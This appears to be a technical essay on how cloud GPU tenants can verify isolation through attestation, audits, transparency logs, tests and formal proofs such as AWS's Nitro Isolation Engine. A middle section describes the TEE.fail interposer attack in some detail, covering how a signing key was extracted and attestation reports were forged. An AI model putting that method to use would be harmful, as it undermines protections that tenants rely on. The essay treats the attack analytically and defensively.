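The security processor combines these bytes with the launch digest, the firmware versions and the VM's settings, and signs the whole report. A program called a verifier, run by the hospital or a third party, then checks the report. It follows the certificates from the signature back to AMD's root certificate, which it obtained in advance, and checks that AMD hasn't revoked any of them. It recomputes the hash of the nonce and the public key, and compares the launch digest with a reference value, the hash of the software image that the hospital approved.

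A verifier that stopped there could still accept an unprotected VM. One setting permits debugging, which lets the hypervisor read the VM's memory, and the VM's report would still have a valid signature. The verifier also has to check two firmware versions, the one now running and the oldest one the operator can return to. Otherwise the operator could pass the check and later load an old version with a known flaw. The hospital should send its key only if all of this matches its policy.

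Intel adds a link to the chain by having each processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which Intel certifies, sign a separate attestation key. That key signs the reports, according to *EnclaveX* (2026). An NVIDIA GPU also signs a report that includes the verifier's nonce, and the verifier compares each measurement with a reference value. *EnclaveX* explains that the verifier assumes the GPU is in an expected state if all the measurements match.

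### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded the approved software, but that software may still have flaws. For example, a VM running one of the vLLM versions that listened on every network interface would still produce the expected digest.

The launch digest also covers only the start. If an intruder exploits the serving program an hour later, a new report will contain the same digest. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of rented machines that repeats the check throughout each machine's life. This should catch a machine that restarts with different software, but probably not an intruder who changes only what is in memory. The digest may also miss part of the start, as in Meta's system, where the VM loaded some settings after the measurement.

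The tenant can compute a reference value for its own software, but not for NVIDIA's closed firmware. According to Intel, NVIDIA's attestation service compares a GPU's evidence with reference values that NVIDIA also stores. A match shows that the firmware is NVIDIA's, but the tenant still has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

An attestation report also does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing attestation certifies only what code is running. A processor in a garage can produce the same valid report as one in a guarded data centre.

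### Genuine reports from the wrong machines

A Vera Rubin rack contains 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors and 18 DPUs, plus switches and other network cards. All of them could return valid reports while the tenant's model ran somewhere else. For example, an operator could run the model on an unprotected GPU and fetch the report from a protected one in another building. Sending the same nonce to every device doesn't prevent this, because the operator can forward the nonce to the other building too.

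The reports therefore have to be tied together. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* puts the GPU's report into the part of the Intel report that the VM can fill in, so the processor's signature covers both. The cluster design by Asad and colleagues also includes GPU evidence in one combined report per server, with the processor as the trust anchor. This should stop an operator from swapping in another GPU's report, provided the approved software in the VM takes the report from the GPU its driver is using.

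Everything then depends on the processor's signature. Somebody who could forge it could attach any GPU report they liked.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company showed in *TEE.fail* that they could forge it. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets other equipment record the traffic. They bought the parts second-hand for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

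The recorded traffic is encrypted, but Intel's server processors use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can't decrypt the data directly, but can recognise it when it appears again.

Intel requires at least eight memory modules for its confidential VMs, and the interposer could observe only one of the sixteen channels to them. Chuang and colleagues worked out how the processor distributes addresses over the modules, then changed the operating system's kernel to put the memory they wanted to watch on the channel they could observe. They also emptied the processor's caches to force each read out to memory, and controlled the protected program closely enough to start recording at the right moment.

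The attackers targeted the protected Intel program that holds the PCK. To sign something, the program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a one-time secret number $k$. It first fills a table with multiples of the point, then works through $k$ a few bits at a time, looking up the table entry for each group. The attackers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the program filled the table. When the same ciphertext appeared during a lookup, they knew which entry the program had read and therefore the corresponding bits of $k$.

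The rest is arithmetic. The signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$. If $h$ is the hash of the signed message and $n$ a public constant, the private key is

$$d = r^{-1}(s\,k - h) \bmod n$$

Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from machines that Intel's own checks rated "UpToDate", so the operators had not neglected any updates. With the PCK, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for any software. Goodin (2025) adds in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that even a computer with another company's processor could then pass as one with Intel's protection.

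The GPU was easier to fake because NVIDIA's reports did not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The researchers presented a valid report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. "We don't even own a GPU to begin with," they wrote, as Goodin reports. They faked the GPU for two applications built on dstack, the software that Yin and Wang used for their B300 tests. Both applications, one of which was a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

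AMD's newest server processors hide a VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer on the memory connection can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used one on these processors to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential VM.

### Who could carry out the attack, and what the chip makers replied

An attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system's kernel. An outsider would struggle to get both, but the operator already has them. Goodin says the attack takes three minutes with equipment that fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and the attacker doesn't need to reconnect the equipment afterwards.

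All three chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and states that such attacks remain out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller memory protection would significantly raise the cost of running a server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs. Because the attack breaks Intel's protections, most of that reduction would have to come from the physical controls.

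Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a server in a large cloud company's guarded building, but tenants usually buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. The argument that physical attacks don't scale is also much weaker for attestation than for memory. An attacker who wants to read a particular tenant's memory with an interposer must tamper with that tenant's server. But they can forge attestation reports with a key stolen from any vulnerable server, perhaps a second-hand one in their own home, and the key works until Intel or the verifier rejects it.

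Existing processors have no complete fix. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption through an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain usable for the foreseeable future. Software can make its secrets harder to recognise by storing a changing counter beside each piece of data, so the ciphertext doesn't repeat. That requires a special memory layout, and Goodin describes it as only a short-term measure.

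Many services now check where the server is. One way is to keep an allowlist of individual processors known to be in secure buildings, so that an attacker can't use a key taken from a processor elsewhere. Another is the design by Rezabek and colleagues, which uses the trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records how a machine started and signs the record. Their verifier compares the confidential VM's measurements with the TPM's and accepts them only if both come from the same physical machine. This is meant to stop what they call a mix-and-match proxy attack, in which an attacker presents evidence from different machines as if it came from one.

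The infrastructure provider supplies the TPM evidence, so a tenant who adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider must now trust it about the machine's location. This still seems a reasonable trade for a tenant who mostly fears dishonest employees or unknown resellers. The evidence doesn't help if the provider is the attacker or if a government orders it to attack.

By mid-2026, NVIDIA had not finished binding its own devices into trusted subsystems. In the summary of a June talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, called binding separate components one of the remaining challenges and listed "relay and substitution attacks" among the reasons to do it.

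### Which switches, and which routes?

On Hopper servers, a tenant that uses several GPUs gets all eight. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode covers the eight GPUs and four switches. NVLink traffic is unencrypted to save time, but no other tenant uses the links, so an incorrect route can't expose data to one.

Tenants on a B300 server share the NVLink switches. Yin and Wang found that a tenant can verify its VM, its GPUs and their confidential mode, and can see which GPUs its links connect. The tenant can't verify which Fabric Manager program configured its partition, what settings that program used, or what routing tables the switches are using. Those tables determine where the tenant's NVLink traffic can go.

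Encryption limits the harm a wrong route could do. In the two-GPU tests by Yin and Wang, the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, so data misrouted to another tenant's GPU should be unreadable there. A wrong route could still let a neighbour slow the links or learn something from their timing, and the affected tenant would have no evidence of whether this was happening.

NVSwitches produce signed reports, but the results a verifier can return don't show which GPUs a switch lets communicate. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists these results, which cover the nonce, the signature, the certificates and whether NVIDIA has revoked them, the firmware, secure boot and debugging. Optional entries identify the switch and its physical links to GPUs. A verifier could compare those links with the identities of the tenant's GPUs to detect a report from a switch in another server. However, the list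 has no entry for routing tables, and two GPUs can be wired to the same switch even if it blocks traffic between them.

Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in an attestable VM and having it sign the routing state. They also mention TDISP, but it would not close this gap alone. TDISP covers the connection between a confidential VM and one device, while the routing tables are in switches that another program controls.

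Vera Rubin doesn't yet appear to have closed it either. VentureBeat reported at the announcement that customers could verify the rack cryptographically instead of relying on a contract. Five months later, Nertney and Gilson still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. The summary of their talk mentions neither Fabric Manager nor routing tables. NVIDIA now offers signed measurements for the Rubin generation's NVLink 6 switch chip, so a verifier can check more of the parts.

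### What a tenant can learn about the DPU

A BlueField-3 can also prove what firmware it is running. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates on the card. NVIDIA installs the fourth in write-protected memory during production. The card creates the last two each time it starts, and the sixth certificate's key signs the firmware measurements.

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists eleven of them:

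- the firmware version and a device identifier
- three hashes of firmware, for the security controller, the network part and the Arm cores
- two hashes of the counters that prevent a return to old firmware
- four hashes of security settings

NVIDIA supplies reference values for the version, the identifier and the three firmware hashes. It supplies none for the other six, presumably because they differ from card to card. An operator could record them when a card arrives and watch for changes, but an outsider has nothing to compare them with. Even if the settings include Zero Trust mode, a tenant couldn't tell from an unfamiliar hash whether the mode was on.

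The list has no separate entry for the virtual switch, the operator's services or the active network rules. A card with genuine firmware but no network rules could therefore produce the same firmware hashes as a correctly configured one.

Most tenants can't request even these measurements. The requests in NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* go to the card's management controller, which tenants can't reach, and use its administrator password. An operator could submit a tenant's nonce and pass on the signed reply. The operator couldn't forge the reply but could choose which card produced it, and the tenant would have difficulty proving that it came from the card in front of its server. TEE.fail exploited the same weakness with a borrowed GPU report.

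Amazon gives its customers more direct access to evidence about something else. In September 2025, AWS (2025) introduced attestation for ordinary rented servers, which lets a customer verify that a server started from an approved image. AWS's key service can then refuse to let any other server use a key. The measurements are in numbered registers of a virtual TPM. Such a register starts at a fixed value, and each new component changes it:

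$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

Software can add to a register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and their order.

AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the first two registers would normally measure the early boot code, which AWS controls. AWS keeps them constant so that it can update that code without changing the result. The customer can therefore check its own boot software, but not AWS's. The Nitro hypervisor signs the attestation document. None of the registers covers the firmware on the Nitro Cards, which AWS can update while customers' programs are running.

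| | BlueField-3 | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request the evidence | Whoever can log in to the card's management controller | The customer |
| Who signs it | The card, under NVIDIA's certificates | AWS's hypervisor |
| Firmware of the card | Included | Not included |
| The tenant's own software | Not included | Included |
| Active network rules | Not included | Not included |

A document signed by AWS's own software is good evidence for a customer worried about its own administrators, which is the use AWS describes, but it is of little use to a tenant who distrusts AWS.

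Adding a DPU's active rules would be harder than adding another hash, because the rules change whenever workers start or stop. A hash of all of them would soon match no reference value, and a complete list would reveal other tenants' addresses. The DPU could perhaps sign a short statement about one tenant's network, such as which machines may send traffic to it. The tenant would also need the same assurance about its neighbours' DPUs, because those DPUs stop the neighbours from reaching its network.

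### Audits, published software and transparency logs

Other evidence can fill some of these gaps.

| Evidence | What it can cover that attestation misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Buildings, staff access and the way the operator writes its rules | It covers one period, and customers have to trust the auditor |
| Published software | What the measured program does | Somebody has to read it |
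| Transparency log | Whether everyone is getting the same software | It can expose a bad version but not block it |
| Active tests | How the rules work in practice | They cover only the paths that the tester tries |

Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, calls claims without assurance "veneer security" and lists what AWS offers instead, including a 2022 design paper, NCC Group's 2023 architecture review, and service terms that restrict AWS's access to customers' data. For a tenant who wants to know whether AWS staff could log in to the machines, the review is more useful than a hash. But AWS launched a new component for separating virtual machines in 2026, and the card firmware may have changed many times since the review. An attestation is out of date within hours, but a new one costs almost nothing, whereas few operators will pay for an architecture review every month.

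An outsider needs access to the software to know what a reported hash represents. If an operator publishes the source code and exact build instructions, they can build the program, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the report. This works only if every build is identical, byte for byte. Apple publishes software images for Private Cloud Compute, which at least let researchers examine the program whose hash a server reports.

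An operator that publishes its software can still prepare a special version for one person. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list to which anyone running it can add entries, but no one can change old ones unnoticed. The log usually stores the hashes of software versions in a tree, where each node above the bottom row is the hash of the two below it. To prove that a version is in a log with $N$ entries, the operator supplies about $\log_2 N$ hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. A user's device can check them almost instantly and refuse to send a prompt to any server whose software isn't listed, as Apple's devices do.

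An operator who wants to run a malicious version then has to publish its hash where researchers may notice it. The operator could still try to show one victim a different log, so independent parties need to compare the copies they receive. Attestation also has to work, because an operator with a key from a TEE.fail attack could claim to run a logged version while running something else.

These methods would suit the control plane well. An operator could publish its Fabric Manager and DPU software, log every version and have auditors check how the software writes the rules. Customers would still lack proof of which rules were in force at a given moment, but a careless or dishonest change would be much harder to hide.

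### Testing the boundary from inside

A tenant can also try to cross the boundary itself. It could rent servers under two accounts and attempt an RDMA write from one to the other, using a valid address and remote key for the target memory. It could also try to reach the management network. These tests check the rules in force, which BlueField's and Nitro's measurements don't cover, and they don't require the operator's cooperation. The tenant should attack only its own accounts, since trying to write to another tenant's memory would probably break the contract and perhaps the law.

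The difficulty is the number of machines. If a fraction $p$ of the operator's servers has a faulty rule, the chance of finding at least one of them by testing $n$ servers at random is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 1% of servers are faulty, a tenant would have to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty server. In NVIDIA's largest Blackwell design, which has 18,432 servers, about 184 would be faulty. The operator can run the test on every machine after every change, so a tenant may do better to ask for those results than to rent hundreds of servers. Any successful crossing proves that the boundary has failed, but a blocked attempt doesn't prove that the operator would stop a different one.

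Tests can also identify hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a probe that an ordinary tenant can run on a rented GPU. It measures small differences in how long parts of the memory take to respond, which vary from one chip to another, and combines them with evidence of the machine's place on the network. The probe needs no vendor key and works on consumer cards that have no attestation of this kind. It could help a tenant notice that the operator had replaced the GPU, but it can't detect an operator copying the GPU's memory, because data can be read without changing how fast the chip responds.

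## Which parts of the boundary have been proved correct?

A tenant who tests the boundary can try only some of the ways to cross it. Suppose a function on a network card takes a 64-bit address and a 64-bit length and decides whether to permit an access. It has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about $10^{22}$ years.

In formal verification, engineers specify what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets the specification for every input and every state. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes one common method. Engineers give each function a contract, which sets out what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. They work backwards from the desired result to find the least demanding condition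 under which the code produces it, then prove that the contract guarantees this condition. For the expression $x + y$, the condition is that the sum doesn't overflow.

A program called a proof assistant checks every logical step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. People still have to read the specification, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. Testing is still necessary because it runs on the machine itself, while the proof covers only a model of it.

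### One secret on two imaginary servers

The most useful property to prove for tenants is noninterference. Suppose tenants A and B have virtual machines on the same server, A's memory contains a decryption key, and a second server is identical except that A's key is different. Both servers go through the same steps. Noninterference means that B can never observe a difference between the two servers. Any such difference would give B some information about the key.

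For example, when A's virtual machine shuts down, the hypervisor may give one of its memory pages to B. If the hypervisor wipes the page first, B finds zeros on both servers. Otherwise, B finds a different key on each, and the property fails.

A program can also leak a secret without copying it. In an example from Amazon Science, a machine has one private and one public register, and a program checks the private register to decide whether to write a 1 into the public one. Anyone who can read the public register then learns something about the private one.

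Real systems release some information on purpose. For example, if A sends B a message, B should be able to read it. The specification therefore lists the permitted releases, and the proof shows that B learns nothing else. This list needs careful reading, because the theorem would guarantee almost nothing if the list permitted too much.

Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, explains how to prove noninterference one step at a time. Write $s_1 \sim_B s_2$ if B can't distinguish state $s_1$ from state $s_2$, and let $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ be the states after the next step. The engineers have to prove that

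$$s_1 \sim_B s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; s_1' \sim_B s_2'$$

They also have to prove that if B shouldn't notice a step, the state looks the same to B before and after it. If both statements hold for every kind of step, B can't distinguish the two servers after any number of steps.

Noninterference is especially hard to test because no single run can violate it. A tester would have to compare pairs of runs, and could cover only a limited number of secrets and sequences of steps.

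### Earlier proofs

The microkernel seL4, a very small operating system core, was the first realistic operating system with a proof of this kind. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C took about 20 person-years. The seL4 team first proved that the code meets its specification, and later proved noninterference. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts, although they still test the unverified parts and some of the assumptions.

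SeKVM, from 2021, applied similar methods to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Barthe describes proofs of confidentiality and integrity for a model of SeKVM, including one that allows for processors reordering their memory operations. Ordinary Linux, which doesn't have this protection, contained the KVM flaw that exposed a DigitalOcean host's memory in 2026.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026. It separates virtual machines on servers with Graviton5, AWS's own 192-core processor.

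The Nitro Hypervisor previously enforced isolation as well as running device drivers and AWS's business logic. AWS hadn't designed it for verification, and its other tasks would have made a proof much harder, so AWS moved the isolation code into a small new program beneath the hypervisor. This follows what John Rushby called a separation kernel in 1981, a minimal component that enforces isolation and leaves every other decision to software outside it.

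The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory they get and when they run. But it can no longer access their memory or processor registers, and must send requests to the engine through a small set of calls. The engine checks each request before acting on it. According to Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine mainly controls the stage-two translation tables, which convert the addresses that a virtual machine treats as physical memory into real ones, so a virtual machine can't reach a page that isn't in its table. An intruder in the hypervisor could presumably still stop a tenant's machine from running, but would need a flaw in the engine to read that machine's memory.

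AWS wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted form of the programming language Rust. To make code easier to reason about, μRust leaves out features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which version of a function to call while it is running. The models and proofs are written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They grew from about 260,000 lines at the announcement to about 330,000 by the launch. The whole proof took half an hour to check on an ordinary laptop when it had about 250,000 lines.

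| Property | What AWS proved about the verified calls |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Each call does exactly what its specification requires, and always finishes |
| Memory safety | The code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use |
| No runtime errors | The code never stops because of an unexpected value |
| Confidentiality | An observer learns nothing about a virtual machine's private state except permitted releases |
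| Integrity | Operations on one virtual machine don't change another's private state |

The specifications are detailed. In an example from Amazon Science, a virtual processor sends the engine a request to switch that same processor on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the specification requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn". It also requires everything else in the system to stay the same, which rules out hidden side effects.

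With 192 cores, several calls may reach the engine at once. The confidentiality proof treats each call as an indivisible step, which is realistic only if the engine's locks keep simultaneous calls from interfering. Mulligan says AWS proved the locks correct separately, with two other tools. AWS has promised a fuller account of how it reasons about concurrent code.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only part of one Nitro component, the Isolation Engine, although AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Saidi states that the proof covers the calls for starting, running and ending a virtual machine. *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*, by Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), who worked on the proof, also lists power management, various utility calls and some of the code that handles failed memory accesses as covered. Mulligan's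 announcement was too broad in describing the engine as correct "for all operations".

Becker and colleagues list the management of PCI devices and virtual interrupts as future work. A proof for PCI devices would be especially important in a GPU cluster, because GPUs and network cards connect to the host over PCIe. A mistake in the code that manages these devices might give one tenant's device access to another tenant's memory.

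The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly and that the model of the Graviton5 processor is accurate. Because the proof concerns the source code, a compiler that mistranslated a check could break isolation without making any theorem false. According to Amazon Science, the team tested whether the model and the real system agree by running code generated from its specifications.

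The properties that AWS lists do not include timing. Noninterference covers only what the observer in the model can see. Barthe explains that a proof about side channels therefore needs a model of what leaks, such as which memory addresses a program uses. Without one, two servers can count as indistinguishable even if a request takes longer on one of them.

AWS handles side channels mainly by sharing less hardware. According to AWS documentation, each virtual machine gets its own processor cores, so tenants never share the two levels of cache inside a core. This should stop many known attacks, but the published theorems don't cover this design rule. Tenants presumably still share the processor's larger cache and its connection to memory.

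AWS hasn't announced the engine for any GPU server. It first appeared in the general-purpose M9g and M9gd types, and IT Brief UK reports that AWS later added it to types designed for CPU-heavy work. AWS's Grace Blackwell servers use NVIDIA's Grace processor as the host instead of Graviton5. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that when AWS launched its Rubin servers on 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Garman, named "enhanced security through Nitro" as a reason to rent NVIDIA GPUs from AWS. The Nitro Cards may well justify that claim, but GPU tenants don't yet appear to benefit from the proofs. A tenant on bare metal couldn't benefit anyway, because there is no hypervisor for the engine to control.

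### Can outsiders check it?

Outsiders can't yet repeat the half-hour check. At the launch, Saidi wrote that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. AWS has published a white paper and open-sourced AutoCorrode, the library it built for reasoning about μRust. Researchers at PLDI, a conference on programming languages, could also try exercises based on the real proofs, according to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026).

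This lets experts judge the method, but to judge the result they also need the complete specification, including exactly what the hypervisor may learn about a virtual machine. NCC Group's review of Nitro predates the engine.

### What a proof for a DPU would need

AWS's engine protects memory on one server. On bare metal, and on the networks between GPU servers, tenants depend on the DPU and the cards it controls. AWS has proved some of the code on its Nitro Cards, and SADRA proves properties of a model of its design. A proof that a commercial DPU keeps tenants apart would have to cover much more than either of these.

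| Part | What the proof would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Card firmware | No command from a tenant can corrupt the card's memory or settings | The vendor's code is closed |
| Flow-table hardware | The embedded switch applies exactly the rules in its tables | It requires a precise model of the circuits |
| Drivers and virtual switch on the Arm cores | Only approved rules reach the tables | They run on a full Linux system |
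| The rules | Traffic passes only between machines that should communicate | Somebody has to define "should" |

A firmware proof could prevent flaws like CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351, in which a crafted command caused a write outside the reserved memory. The proof would have to cover every possible command, because a bare-metal tenant can replace the host driver. The driver therefore doesn't need its own proof.

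Verifying all the software on the Arm cores is unrealistic because Linux is so large. A DPU maker could instead copy AWS's approach by putting a small program beneath Linux and allowing only that program to write to the flow tables. The virtual switch would then have to submit each rule to this program for installation. An attacker who took over Linux could still submit bad rules, so the program would also need its own protected record of which tenant owns which addresses.

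The specification of the rules might begin with a simple requirement:

$$\text{card delivers } p \text{ from } a \text{ to } b \;\Rightarrow\; (a, b) \in \text{policy}$$

Here $p$ is a packet, $a$ and $b$ are machines, and the policy is a list of permitted pairs. A BlueField applies an earlier decision to later packets in the same flow, so the specification has to define how soon packets between two machines must stop after the operator removes that pair from the list.

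A full noninterference theorem would be false for a shared BlueField-3. In the *Noisy Neighbor* tests, one tenant's requests sharply reduced another's bandwidth, so the second tenant could observe what the first was doing. The designers could omit speed from the theorem's definition of what a tenant can observe, but the theorem would then not cover a real side channel. Or they could give each tenant a fixed share of the card, as FairNIC does, and accept that some capacity will go unused.

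The firewall rules are the most practical part of the boundary to check today. Barthe describes a program that finds conflicts between rules, such as when one permits a connection that another forbids. Its developers proved the program correct and used it on policies with several hundred thousand rules. Other researchers generated tests automatically from a mathematical description of a firewall's policy. An operator could use both methods without access to NVIDIA's firmware, but neither can detect a consistent mistake, such as an administrator assigning a server to the wrong tenant.

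### Proofs written with AI

The effort that proofs require has long been a good reason not to attempt a project of this size, but it is now falling quickly. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they verified a complete operating system kernel at MIT in 102 days with the help of AI agents running Claude Code.

The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like teaching system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Despite its size, it runs on several cores at once, handles interrupts and has a file system that must survive power failures. Its designers did not write it with verification in mind. The proof, written in the Rocq proof assistant, has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel.

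One of its theorems covers what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. To prove this, the agents had to account for everything that could go wrong between the command and the output, including another core changing a page table at the same time. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it, and one bug in the official RISC-V processor model that the proof relies on.

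The xv6 proof took less than one person-year, assuming both researchers worked on it full time. Per line of code, that is roughly 1/25 to 1/15 of the human time seL4 needed. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because seL4's developers had to invent much of the method, and the figure excludes the cost of running the AI. The xv6 proof doesn't cover noninterference, so one process might still be able to learn another's secrets through the kernel.

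Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave the agents the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions were about three times as long as their paper. They didn't have to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks them, but they did have to make sure that the final theorem was worth proving.

He and colleagues tested a narrower use of AI, in which people wrote the theorems and the system only had to find proofs. Their system combined small language models with Isabelle's own search tools and proved up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4, while an earlier system had proved less than 10%. Experts who worked with the new system spent 71.1% less effort on writing proofs, on average. Two general models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to prove an example that took a human three steps. Those models are now about a year old, though, and the xv6 project suggests that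 newer agents are far more capable.

A DPU maker could therefore probably verify a small rule-checking program of a few thousand lines. This would be harder for outsiders, even with the same AI tools, because BlueField's firmware is closed and its embedded switch doesn't appear to have a public model. The xv6 team, by contrast, could download both the kernel's source code and a precise model of the processor.

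### Is the proved code running?

Even with a complete proof, a tenant wouldn't know what is running on a particular server. AWS's theorems are about Rust source code. A compiler has to translate that code, and AWS's deployment system then has to install the result on each server. If someone replaced the engine with a different program, the theorems would still be true of the source code, but the tenant would be unprotected.

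Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed the compiler from this chain by proving their theorem about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, but someone could still start a machine with different bytes.

AWS's evidence about installation comes from its own controls and NCC Group's review of them. AWS says the review examined the claims that servers run only tested, signed software and that no employee can install code on them directly. A customer who trusts AWS may find this sufficient. Other customers can't use AWS's attestation to verify the installation, because it measures the customer's software, not the engine.

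Independent evidence would require AWS to publish the source code, the proofs and exact build instructions, and the hardware to sign a measurement of the engine. Each update would need the same evidence, since a proof about one version may not hold for the next. Saidi says AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features, but a tenant currently has no way to check whether the version on its server is one that AWS has verified.
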